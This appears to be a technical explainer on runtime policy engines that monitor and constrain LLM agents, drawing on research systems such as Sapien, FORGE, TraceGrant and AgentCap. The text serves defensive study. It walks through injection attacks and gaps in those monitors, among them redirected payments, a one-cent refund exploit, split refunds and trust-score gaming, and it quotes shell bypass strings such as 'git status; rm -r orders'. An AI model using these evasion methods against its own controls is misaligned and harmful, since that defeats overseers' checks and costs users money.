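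Engines for agents usually block a forbidden call and let the agent continue. This works better for the assistant, because after a lookup it can still email a colleague or answer the employee who asked.

### Safety properties and edit automata

Schneider proved that if a monitor can only watch and halt a program, the rules it can enforce are all safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does later can repair it. The email rule is a safety property because no later call can take back an email.

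Now suppose the support agent must follow every refund with a note on the order that gives the reason. Just after the refund, the run doesn't yet obey the rule, but it will once the agent writes the note. A monitor that blocks the refund also stops agents that would have written the note, while one that allows it may let the agent finish without writing anything. A ten-minute deadline would set when the violation occurs, but the monitor couldn't prevent it by refusing calls, because the time would run out anyway.

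Letting the agent continue after a refusal doesn't help as long as the engine has to decide each call on the spot. In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also hold steps back and insert steps of its own. It could enforce the rule about notes as follows:

1. The agent calls `process_refund`, and the monitor holds the call.
2. If the agent then calls `add_note` for the same order, the monitor releases the refund, followed by the note.
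3. If the agent finishes without a note, the refund never takes place.

Whatever such a monitor lets through must obey the rule, and the monitor must not change the effect of a run that already obeys it. The second requirement is difficult for agents because each call is supposed to return a result to the model. If the refund tool normally returns a confirmation number, the monitor has no real number to return while it holds the refund, and a made-up one could end up in a message to the customer.

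The retailer can more easily require the note first. "No refund before a note" is a safety property, and enforcing it takes two states per order.

Even the email rule only approximates the retailer's goal that outsiders learn nothing from customer records. An email reveals something about a record if the assistant would have written it differently had the record been different. The monitor can't determine this from a single run, so it enforces a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless messages.

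### The Chinese Wall

The best-known rule based on past actions is the Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 for consultants who advise competing companies. Each company's confidential files form a dataset, and the datasets of rival companies form a conflict class. A consultant may open any company's files first, but after that she may not open the files of its rivals.

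Let H be the set of datasets she has already read. Then

may read d ⇔ for every h in H, h = d or class(h) ≠ class(d).

A user who has read Bank A's files cannot read those of Bank B, which is in the same conflict class, but can still read an oil company's. An automaton enforcing this policy needs a state for every possible history. With three conflict classes of four companies each, the user has read either nothing or one company's files in each class, which makes 5³ = 125 states, so it is simpler to store the user's history, H, directly.

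Brewer and Nash also restrict writing. Suppose one agent has read files from Bank A and the oil company, and another has read files from Bank B and the oil company. If the first agent saves Bank A's plans among the oil company's files, the second can read them there. The write rule prevents this by barring an agent that has read two companies' confidential files from writing to either company's files. A firm that wants its agents to write reports therefore needs a separate agent for each client.

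The engine also has to attach the history to the right principal. If the history starts empty in every session, an employee can read Bank A's files through one session and Bank B's through the next. The engine should record everything the employee has seen, whichever agent fetched it. But an attacker could then lock her out of Bank A, her actual client, by injecting an instruction to open Bank B's files first.

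### A Sapien policy, step by step

The Chinese Wall applies to every task, but a general assistant also needs history-based rules that apply to only one task. Suppose a user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write a rule naming the recipient beforehand, because the agent has to find the name in the transaction list. Sapien, the engine by Tiffany and colleagues, has a language model write a policy that can refer to results the agent has not yet seen. This model, the policy generator, reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, in line with an approach called contextual agent security.

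A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a pattern of the kind programmers use to search text, but it describes sequences of tool calls:

```
get_order . process_refund      # the first, then the second
send_email + post_message       # one of the two
search_web*                     # any number of times
(get_order . process_refund) || (search_web . send_email)
                                # both pairs, interleaved in any way
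```

The engine permits a call if the calls so far, with the new one added, could begin a sequence that fits the pattern. The agent may therefore stop at any point, so Sapien enforces a safety property. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien does not prevent an injection from making the agent give up.

A policy can also store a call and its result under a name and test later arguments against them. For the refund to last week's sender, it might look like this:

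```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_user),
           amount=PREDICATE(was_received))

def paid_user(r):       # did r pay the user last week?
    return any(t.sender == r for t in last_week(history))

def was_received(a):    # did a payment of this size arrive?
    return any(t.amount == a for t in last_week(history))
```

Here `last_week` stands for a helper function that picks out last week's incoming payments. Suppose Dana sent the user $80 on Thursday.

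1. At the start, the policy permits only `list_transactions`, so the engine refuses any immediate payment.
2. The agent fetches the list. The engine stores it as `history` and moves to the second step.
3. A hijacked agent proposes to send $80 to an attacker. `paid_user` returns false, and the engine refuses the call. The refusal identifies the argument that failed and includes the source code of the test.
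4. The agent proposes $80 to Dana. Both tests succeed and the payment runs. The pattern ends there, so the engine refuses a second payment.

An allowlist with the same two tools would have let the payment in step 3 through.

This policy still has a gap, because each test in Sapien's grammar examines only one argument. If an attacker sent the user one cent last week and someone else sent $2,000, the policy permits a $2,000 "refund" to the attacker. A tool that refunded a transaction by its number would close the gap. Tiffany and colleagues argue more generally that narrower tools allow tighter policies.

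### Deferred policies and narrow questions

Some requests leave the whole task to a document. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list" and gives a web address, the generator can't know which tools the agent will need. Sapien lets it leave a hole in the policy:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

After fetching the page, the agent asks Sapien to fill the hole. `gen_todo` turns the page's text into an instruction, and the policy generator writes a sub-policy for it. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the sub-policy permits sending one invoice to the accounting department and one summary to Alice. Progent, by contrast, may rewrite its rules after any tool result.

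Outside text does reach the generator this way. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, much as if its text were part of the request, and that an attacker who can edit the list doesn't need an injection. Their argument is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but weaker for an email thread or a shared document, where the user may trust only some of the people writing in it.

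Sapien can also ask an LLM judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes `notes.md`. The judge receives only the two texts. An injection in the notes may mislead it, but a wrong answer can't permit a call that the policy's other conditions forbid. In this example, those conditions still limit the agent to one email to Alice.

### Keeping track of several possibilities

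An automaton can be in several states at once, and in Sapien each state has its own stored results. Tiffany and colleagues call a state q and its stored results ρ a configuration, written (q, ρ). A call may run if at least one active configuration permits it.

Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer Bob's question. Each subtask begins with an email search, and the policy leaves the search terms open. When the agent searches for "Bob", the engine can't tell which subtask the search belongs to, so it keeps both possibilities:

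| Call | Possible assignments of searches to subtasks |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | Invoice = search 1, or question = search 1 |
| Search for "Acme" | Invoice = 1 and question = 2, or invoice = 2 and question = 1 |
| Forward the invoice | Invoice = 2 and question = 1 |
| Reply to Bob | Invoice = 2 and question = 1 |

The third call determines which configuration the engine keeps, because only the second search found an invoice from Acme. The engine drops the other configuration and then checks the reply against the first search.

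The number of possible configurations can grow quickly. Five subtasks that each begin with one unrestricted search would leave 5! = 120 configurations after five searches. A generator that fixes the search terms avoids this growth but may block a good search.

### How many attacks Sapien's policies rule out

Most tests plant injections and count how often they work, so the result depends partly on how well the model resists them. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume the attacker already controls the agent completely. They count an attack as successful if the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They also assume that the LLM judge always gives the answer the attacker needs, and that a hole filled from text the attacker controls permits every tool.

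Automatic checks settle most cases. An attack fails if it needs a tool that the policy forbids throughout, and it succeeds if the policy permits the benchmark's own attack sequence or one that an adversarial model finds. The researchers judged the rest by hand. These are the shares of attacks that the policies ruled out:

| Test | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
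| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool unrelated to the user's task. Toolathlon has no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote some that misuse the task's own tools and data. In one, the agent summarizes job interviews and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". An allowlist can hardly stop this, so the twofold advantage partly reflects the choice of attacks. That choice is reasonable, since a real attacker would also use whatever tools the task requires.

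Over 80% of the successful attacks on both benchmarks depended on the meaning of text. For example, the policy had to let the agent write the interview summary, and no fixed test could distinguish a false summary from a true one. On Toolathlon, another 16% succeeded because the generator wrote a looser policy than it could have, such as one that restricted a file's folder but not its name. The AgentDojo figure understates Sapien's protection a little, because 36% of the successes there came from a goal that only requires the agent to say a certain sentence, which involves no tool call.

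### The cost in failed tasks and time

Agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. Their success rate on the full Toolathlon set was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On the 20-task subset, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Tiffany and colleagues trace many failures to the generator's wrong guesses about data it had never seen. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, mostly because the refused call was the only way to make the requested change.

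The checks themselves take less than a millisecond, but writing the policy is slow:

| Seconds per task | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 12–62 | 30–62 | 66–144 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 | 577 | 679 |

On Toolathlon's long tasks, Sapien adds 24% to the running time. On the tasks the agent completes both with and without a policy, it makes about a fifth fewer model calls with one. Sapien shows the agent the staged policy, which probably serves as a plan. On AgentDojo's short tasks, about two-thirds of the time goes into writing the policy. Filling a hole takes another 74 to 196 seconds, so a user who wants a quick answer would notice the delay.

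All of this depends on the generator being faithful, which Tiffany and colleagues assume means that it follows its instructions as long as its input contains nothing malicious. Keeping out emails and web pages makes that assumption plausible, but the input still includes the tools' documentation, which the retailer has to review just as it reviews a provider's labels. A faithful generator can also make ordinary mistakes. For example, one AgentDojo policy misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted.

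### FORGE: following influence between agents

A list of past calls is a poor record when several agents work together. Suppose a research agent looks up a customer and passes a summary to a second agent, which then tries to email a supplier. If each agent has its own automaton, the second agent's is still in the Clean state and allows the email. If they share one automaton, a single lookup stops every other agent from emailing outsiders, including agents that never received the summary.

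Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, solve this with a graph. Their system was first called PCAS and is now FORGE. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge connects it to whatever it depended on. The rules are in Datalog, the query language from which Rego descends. Simplified from a published example, the email rule becomes:

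```
FromRecords(e) :- ToolResult(e, "get_customer").
FromRecords(e) :- Depends(e, d), FromRecords(d).

Denied(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), FromRecords(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The second line refers to itself, so the engine can follow a chain of any length:

1. The second agent proposes an email to the supplier.
2. The email depends on that agent's last response, which depends on the summary.
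3. The summary depends on the research agent's response, which depends on the customer record.
4. The email therefore counts as `FromRecords`, and the engine refuses it.

An agent that never received the summary has no such chain and may write to the supplier. The same technique works for approvals. One rule by Palumbo and colleagues requires approval from someone above the requester, however many levels up.

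FORGE comes with a theorem that the engine's decision always matches the policy if all the relevant facts are present and true. Some of these facts can be hard to establish. In one airline test, a customer first says he booked by accident, which doesn't entitle him to cancel, and then says his plans changed. The rule works only if a helper function extracts the original reason from the conversation.

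The early results cover six tasks from τ²-bench, three from the airline and three from the shop. The researchers chose tasks likely to lead to particular violations and ran each one five times with each of three models, for 90 trials in total. In the version that still used the name PCAS, 43 trials succeeded with the rules in the prompt and 84 with enforcement. Yu and colleagues cite 52 and 88 successes for FORGE. The improvement is large in both cases, but results from six tasks chosen to provoke violations are weak evidence about ordinary customer service.

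Enforcement made tasks about 20% slower on average because the agent had to try again after refusals. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in the PCAS version to the models' reasoning and say they were equally common without enforcement. That was true of GPT-5.2 on returns, where it succeeded in two of five trials with or without enforcement, but on the booking task it fell from four successes to two with enforcement. Removing the written rules from the enforced agents' prompt may have contributed to the drop, although five trials are too few to tell.

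### TraceGrant's ledger of obligations

The systems described so far decide what an agent may do next. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records what the agent still has to do. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts: permitted actions, required steps, the sources that later arguments may come from, and the conditions for calling the task complete.

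In their example, the user wants the agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report:

1. The contract permits one message containing the report. It leaves the recipient open but states that the name must come from a workspace query.
2. The ledger lists the query and the message as outstanding, with the message dependent on the query.
3. The agent runs the query. The result may fill in the recipient but can't add a second recipient or another action.
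4. The agent sends the report. TraceGrant compares the actual call and its result with what it authorized, and only then marks the message as done.
5. The agent may now report success. If the mail server had returned an error, TraceGrant would not have accepted that claim.

A monitor can enforce the rule "the agent may not claim success before it has sent the report," which is a safety property. "The agent must send the report" is not a safety property, and TraceGrant can't force the agent to act. The retailer could likewise forbid the agent to claim success before it has written a refund note, although this wouldn't stop a refund from going out without one.

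Liao and colleagues report no successful attacks in 949 AgentDojo cases and 400 from Agent Security Bench. Under attack, agents completed 77.3% and 83.0% of users' tasks, respectively. Sapien was tested on the same number of AgentDojo cases, but the results don't show that TraceGrant is safer, because Sapien's test assumed a complete takeover, while TraceGrant was tested with real attacks on models that may have resisted some of them. TraceGrant's guarantee holds only if the facts it relies on are authentic. If an attacker had changed the owner's address in the workspace, the report would go to the attacker unless another check stopped it.

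### Storing and sharing the history

The email rule needs only one bit of state, but Sapien keeps whole tool results for later tests. If the agent reads 200 emails in a loop, Sapien may keep all 200. FORGE's graph grows with every message, and Palumbo and colleagues mention faster evaluation for long sessions as future work. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a limit of five refunds per hour requires rules that handle timestamps explicitly.

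Remembered state also makes policies harder to analyze. A small automaton is easy to check exhaustively, but Sapien's tests are arbitrary Python functions, which no tool can analyze in general. FORGE's static checks have to treat recursive rules as unknowns, because comparing recursive Datalog programs is undecidable.

When several agents act at once, the engine's record may be out of date. The engine can then approve two simultaneous refunds that are each within a daily limit but together exceed it, or two $80 refunds on a $120 order. To prevent this, the engine has to check the limit and reserve the amount in a single step, then release the amount if the refund fails.

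FORGE has a related problem because its policy engine consists of several workers, each with its own copy of the graph, and a copy can be out of date. Palumbo and colleagues number the updates, and each permission request carries the number of the latest update it depends on. A worker waits until its copy includes that update before it answers, much as Zanzibar uses zookies to avoid answers from old data. This method fails if a tool starts background tasks that FORGE doesn't observe, because their messages never enter the graph.

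An agent with long-term memory can carry data from one session to the next. Suppose the assistant looks up a customer on Monday and saves a note about her. On Tuesday a new session starts in the Clean state, loads the note and emails a supplier. To enforce the email rule, the engine would have to label the note when the assistant saves it and put any session that loads it into the Exposed state. Palumbo and colleagues examine this problem in OpenClaw, a personal agent that several people can use through different channels. Each person has a separate transcript, but all sessions share one memory, which the agent receives with every model call.

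### When one lookup blocks everything

Security researchers call data tainted when the engine marks it and everything derived from it as sensitive or untrusted. The Exposed state is a coarse taint that covers a whole session. The retailer's support agent calls `get_order` at the start of almost every conversation. Under the same email rule, it could then no longer email the customer, whose address is outside the company.

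FORGE's graph is more precise between agents but not within one conversation. A model reads its entire history before each response, and nobody can tell which parts it used, so FORGE records the response as depending on all of it. Once a customer record is in the history, every later call counts as derived from that record, even a request to a supplier for more cardboard boxes.

In testing, the PCAS version of such a rule stopped the attack in all five trials, and the legitimate task succeeded in all five. But that task sent a report to a colleague, and the rule restricts only email to outsiders, so the test doesn't show how much legitimate work the rule would block.

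The retailer can reduce the damage by making the rule narrower. It could let the support agent email the logged-in customer's address on file and ban only other addresses. For the staff assistant, it could give lookups to a separate agent that returns only a fixed field, such as "refund due: yes". The engine would then clear the taint for that field alone, because one word from a fixed list can reveal very little. An employee could also read and approve individual emails, as long as such requests are rare.

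## Repeating the decision during a long session

The hundredth tool call of a session can look exactly like the first and still deserve a different answer. Suppose a refund clerk at the retailer starts an agent at 9:00 to work through a backlog of requests. By noon, several facts behind its permissions may have changed:

| Fact | First call | Hundredth call | Source of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
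| The clerk's job | Refunds | Warehouse | Identity provider |
| Owner of order 8841 | Customer 204 | Customer 377, after two accounts merged | Order database |
| What the agent has read | The clerk's request | 60 customer messages, any of which may hold an injection | The engine's own record |
| Refunds paid today | $0 | $1,900 | A running total |

An engine that looked up every fact again for each call would detect all four changes, but many systems skip some lookups to save time. For example, a login token records the clerk's job as it was when she logged in, and a gateway may reuse an earlier decision.

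### Usage control

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extended access control to cover such changes. In their model, a decision can depend on attributes of the user and the resource, on obligations that someone has to fulfil, and on conditions such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. The system can test any of these before the use starts or while it continues. Some attributes are also mutable, which means that the use itself changes them. (The Clean and Exposed states of the previous section amount to a mutable attribute with two values.)

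For a test during use, the model has two formulas:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ true
stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

A subject may start to exercise a right on an object without any test. The system then stops the use as soon as onA, a test of the subject's and object's attributes, fails. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, only ten people may use a resource at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system lets that person in and ends the session that started earliest. Most real systems would also run a test at the start.

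Tests during use are more helpful for a tool call that runs for an hour, such as one that emails 10,000 customers, than for a refund, which finishes too quickly for anyone to stop it halfway. The retailer can have the emailing tool work in batches of 100 and query the decision point before each batch.

### A daily refund total

A limit on the day's refunds needs a test before use and an attribute that use changes. Let credit(s) be the amount that agent s may still refund today. Adapted from Park and Sandhu's example of pre-paid credit, the rule is:

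allowed(s, o, refund) ⇒ amount ≤ credit(s)
preUpdate: credit(s) := credit(s) − amount

The arrow means that a refund must pass the credit test, but the ownership, $500 and 90-day conditions still apply. If the agent starts the day with $2,000 and has refunded $1,900, it has $100 left, and the engine refuses a $120 refund that it would have allowed at 9:00.

Several details can break the rule. As with any shared limit, the engine has to check the credit and subtract the refund in one step, which Park and Sandhu leave to the implementation. A refund of minus $50, which the original refund rule allows, would raise the credit by $50. If the credit resets at midnight, the agent can refund $2,000 at 23:59 and another $2,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour total would prevent this.

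The retailer also has to decide whether the refund limit applies to each session, each customer or the whole support agent. A session limit resets whenever someone opens a new session. A limit for the whole agent avoids this, but one hijacked conversation could use it up and block every other customer's refund. Setting a small limit for each customer and a larger one for the agent is safer.

*Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as the parts of a usage control system that are hard to specify precisely. XACML already describes ordinary attribute rules adequately.

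### Risk as probability times loss

A spending total treats a refund in a quiet conversation the same as one made just after the agent read a suspicious message. Risk-adaptive access control also considers how likely it is that something is wrong. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, define risk as expected damage:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

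Researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense proposed a model that replaces the yes-or-no clearance test with a risk scale. Rigid clearance rules there had kept people from sharing information and led to ad hoc exceptions that nobody counted. Under the model, the system allows access below a soft boundary and denies it above a hard one. In between, it allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a deduction from the user's risk budget.

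To estimate the probability of a leak, they first compute a "temptation index", which rises with the sensitivity of the document and falls with the user's clearance. An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability. With their sample parameters, a document at sensitivity level 6 gives these values:

| User's clearance level | Probability of a deliberate leak |
|---|---|
| 4 | Almost 100% |
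| 5 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 5.7% |
| 7 | 4.8% |

A traditional system would refuse the user at level 5, whereas this one can let her read the document with precautions. Precautions work less well for payments. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users may do damage before any mitigation takes effect, and closer auditing won't recover a refund that has already been paid. For the middle band, an agent's engine should therefore ask a person before the call runs.

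### Ten refunds of $60

Suppose the retailer estimates that 2% of its agent's refunds are wrong, and that the share rises to 10% once the agent has read untrusted text. It allows a call with a risk of up to $5, asks a supervisor about one between $5 and $10, and denies anything above $10. Each conversation also has a risk budget of $10.

A customer, or an injected note, now gets the agent to make ten refunds of $60 on different orders. Each has a risk of 0.02 × $60 = $1.20, so each would pass on its own. Together they have a risk of $12, the same as a single refund of $600:

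| Refund | Risk of this call | Total risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1.20 | $1.20 | Allow |
| 8th | $1.20 | $9.60 | Allow |
| 9th | $1.20 | $10.80 | Deny |
| 10th | $1.20 | $10.80 if it ran | Deny |

The first eight refunds still pay out $480. With a fixed probability, the $10 budget is equivalent to a $500 spending cap. It becomes more useful when the probability changes. After the agent reads an untrusted message, a $60 refund has a risk of $6 and goes to a supervisor, while a $120 refund has a risk of $12 and fails.

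Deducting the full risk of each request from the budget, as Cheng and colleagues' prototype does, is a better choice here than one of their proposals, which deducts only the part of the risk above the soft boundary. Under that proposal, all ten refunds would leave the budget unchanged.

Every decision in this example depends on the figures of 2% and 10%, which are invented. Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses too, but reply that every access rule is a guess about the future. That is partly true, since whoever sets a $500 cap is also guessing. But a manager can easily see what a $500 cap does, whereas a wrong probability is hard to spot. In Cheng and colleagues' sample figures, even the most highly cleared user has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, a number that comes from the shape of the curve rather than any record of leaks.

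The retailer can do better for ordinary errors and fraud, because it eventually learns which refunds were wrong. It can then check whether about 2 in 100 of the refunds it rated at a 2% risk were wrong. Past rates are a much poorer guide to prompt injection, since an attacker can change methods as soon as one stops working.

### Letting need outweigh risk

Another version of the idea gives more weight to the harm of refusing access. Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency presented it at a NIST workshop on managing access rights. The concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* gives the example of troops under fire who need classified information whatever the risk of a leak. Its procedure first checks whether the risk is acceptable under the policy. If it is, the policy may still require proof that the person needs the information. If the risk is too high, the policy may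 still allow access when the need is strong enough.

If the retailer used this to lock stolen accounts during a break-in, the evidence of need would have to come from a source the agent can't write to, because an attacker could inject a convincing note about an emergency.

The concept paper calls for nearly all decisions to be instantaneous, and it lists meaningful and consistent risk calculations among the unsolved problems. NIST's report on the workshop describes the approach as promising but says it "cannot be strictly automatic" and must involve human judgment. An agent that makes hundreds of calls would have to wait for that judgment, so overrides should be rare.

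### Revoking permission in a running session

The clerk's move to the warehouse affects none of these totals, and the agent has no reason to report it, so the gateway has to get this information from the identity provider. With ordinary tokens, the gateway gets it only when the token expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says that Azure DevOps could take up to an hour to detect a deleted account this way.

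The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one system send such news to another as a security event. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event for the framework, covering "human or robotic users". They include a revoked session, a changed claim in a token, and a change in risk to low, medium or high. Help Net Security reports in *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* that the foundation has approved both specifications as final.

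For the clerk, the exchange could run as follows:

1. At 11:00 a manager changes her role in the identity provider.
2. The identity provider sends the gateway an event that identifies her token and gives the new role.
3. The gateway updates its copy of the role and discards any decisions it had stored for her.
4. At the agent's next call, the engine evaluates the new role and refuses the refund.

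The gateway must also know which agent sessions belong to the clerk, or the agent will carry on under its own identity. The retailer can't assume that every product handles this event. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules, but not for changed claims. If the retailer's products support only those use cases, the identity provider can revoke the clerk's whole session and make her log in again.

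An old permission survives for

window = min(remaining token lifetime, delay of the event).

Microsoft's implementation in Entra, its identity service, shows how both terms matter. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes revocation as near real time, although an older Microsoft post allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make 180 calls in that time. Because events now trigger revocation, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. If an event never arrives, the window can be as long as 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

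Agents that log in as software rather than as a person need extra care. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) says quick revocation covers only supported software identities that request it.

CAEP events also don't cover orders. If order 8841 changes owner, the engine can detect the change only by reading the order again or by requiring sufficiently recent data, as Zanzibar does with its consistency tokens.

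### Between the check and the call

Even a decision based on current facts can be out of date by the time the tool runs. Suppose the engine approves a $120 refund at 14:05:00. One second later, the customer's bank reverses the original payment. At 14:05:02 the tool issues the refund, so the customer gets the money twice.

Checking again just before the payment shortens this gap but can't remove it. The database can remove it by making the payment conditional. The engine records that it approved the refund for version 17 of the order, and the database releases the money only if the order is still at version 17. This works for facts in the same database, but not for the clerk's role, which another system stores.

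A short-lived permission at least limits the delay. According to Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security*, the security company Delinea can supply a credential when an agent needs it and revoke it when the task ends. The article gives no measurements.

### AgentCap's budgets and trust scores

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines short-lived permissions with a trust score for the agent's behavior. Its engine issues a signed token for each call that passes the policy, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking policy, the token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. To get it, the agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and must already have obtained permission to check the balance.

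The token names the action and the resource but not the recipient or the amount. The engine checks the recipient's origin before it issues the token, so the trusted program that carries the call must pass on exactly the arguments the engine received. If the token included a hash of the arguments, the gateway could check this.

The trust score t starts at 0.8 and changes after each outcome:

normal: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)
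denied or anomalous: t′ = 0.7t

Three denials in a row lower the score to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses permission to change data after the second denial and all permissions after the third.

AgentCap did well on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another test of injected instructions:

| Agent and test | Attack success rate | Task success under attack | Loss of task success without attacks |
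|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the tools and the benchmark's task descriptions. Few companies know their agents' tasks that precisely in advance. With GPT-4o and no attack, Progent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo tasks and AgentCap 78.4%, but a model generated Progent's policies during the run.

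These results provide little evidence of the trust score's effect, because no test removes only the trust score. Much of the protection may come from the provenance check, which rejects a recipient found only in untrusted text. In a smaller test, a version with only call budgets and expiry times did badly. It let eight calls through before the budget ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls.

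A patient attacker can also keep the score above the lowest threshold. By the published formulas, an agent that makes 21 normal calls after every denied one never falls below 0.3. It loses its permissions to change data but can keep reading and probing. An attacker whose calls all pass the policy, as the first eight $60 refunds did, doesn't lower the score at all.

Honest agents may fare worse, because a single denial under the banking policy lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, below the level that `send_money` requires. At 1% recovery per step, the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to qualify again, far more than most customer conversations contain. Suresh and Gao varied the settings in 23 ways and found that the legitimate request in each trial still went through. But each trial contained only one such request, so the test doesn't show what happens to an agent that makes ordinary mistakes.

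The retailer could lower the score only for denials that suggest an attack, such as one triggered by a payee taken from an untrusted message, and not for a mistyped order number. It could also send the agent's next refund to a supervisor for review when the score drops, so that a false alarm delays one customer instead of ending the session.

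## What rules about resources cannot say about a task

A call can pass every check described so far, with every fact up to date, and still not be what the user asked for. An access rule specifies an agent, an action and a resource, such as allowing this assistant to email colleagues. A user's request describes a result, such as sending Alice a faithful summary of the meeting notes. The rule provides no way to check whether the summary is faithful, and it still allows the assistant to email colleagues when the user has asked for something else.

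### One permission under four tasks

Suppose the retailer's staff assistant may send email to any company address and to no other address.

| The user's request | The agent's call | Rule | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Alice a summary of the notes | An accurate summary, to Alice | Allow | Yes |
| The same | A summary that reverses a decision, to Alice | Allow | No |
| Summarize my inbox | A private complaint, forwarded to Alice | Allow | No |
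| Draft a reply to Alice for me to check | The unchecked draft, to Alice | Allow | No |
| Send the supplier the corrected order | The order, to the supplier | Deny | Yes |

Let R be the set of calls the rule permits and Tᵢ the set of calls the user would accept in task i. The rule wrongly allows the calls in R \ Tᵢ and wrongly denies those in Tᵢ \ R. To avoid wrongful denials in any task, R must contain T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ, so each task runs with the permissions of all the others. If the staff write to 200 colleagues and 30 suppliers over a year, the rule must permit 230 recipients, 229 of whom are unnecessary for the note to Alice.

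Fixed rules caused less trouble for older software because, as Tiffany and colleagues explain, its developers knew what each program was for. A backup program needs to read certain files and write to one server, so a single set of permissions fits every run. A general assistant's only fixed purpose is to do what its user asks, which is too broad to turn into a useful rule.

### Tools that can do almost anything

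Resource rules are worst at distinguishing tasks when the tool is general, such as a shell, a database query or a web request. Permission to run shell commands covers reading a log, deleting the order database and sending customer records to a stranger. In all three cases the engine receives a call to the same tool, and only the command text differs.

Matching that text is unreliable. If the retailer allows only commands that start with `git`, the agent can still run `git status; rm -r orders`, because the semicolon starts a second command. If the retailer instead blocks any command containing `rm`, the agent can still delete the files with `find orders -delete`, and the rule also blocks a harmless search for the word "form". A rule that allows only database queries beginning with `SELECT` can still let the agent change data, because in some databases a `SELECT` can call a stored function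 that does so. Even a request that only fetches a web page can send a customer's address to an attacker in the URL.

A proper parser would catch the semicolon, but it can't determine what every script will do once it runs. Limiting the effects is more reliable. The retailer can give the agent a database account limited to reading three tables, a sandbox without network access, and one folder in which it may write. These limits hold however the agent phrases a command. But they are still rules about resources, so the agent can delete the wrong file inside its folder. Narrow tools such as `get_order` give the engine meaningful arguments to check, but the agent can't do any job for which nobody has built a tool.

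### Rules chosen for the task

Another way to narrow R is to write it after the user has made the request. Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed this under the name contextual agent security, and *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes their prototype, Conseca:

1. The user makes a request. A language model reads it together with the tools' documentation and some trusted context, and writes a policy for this task. For the staff assistant, the trusted context could include the company directory.
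2. The agent proposes an action, and ordinary code checks it against the policy.
3. If the policy permits the action, it runs. Otherwise, Conseca returns a rationale, and the agent can try another action or ask the user to confirm.

The policy for the summary might allow the agent to read the notes and email the one Alice in the directory. The policy for the inbox request would leave out `send_email`, so the agent's attempt to forward the complaint in the third row of the table would fail.

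Tiffany and colleagues use one language model to write the rules that restrain another. They argue that this isn't circular because the policy model has a single, well-defined job and reads nothing an attacker wrote. They compare it to a program that reads its command line, gives up the privileges it won't need, and only then opens data from the network. The comparison holds only if the context is trustworthy. If outsiders can add entries to the company directory, a second "Alice" could end up in the policy.

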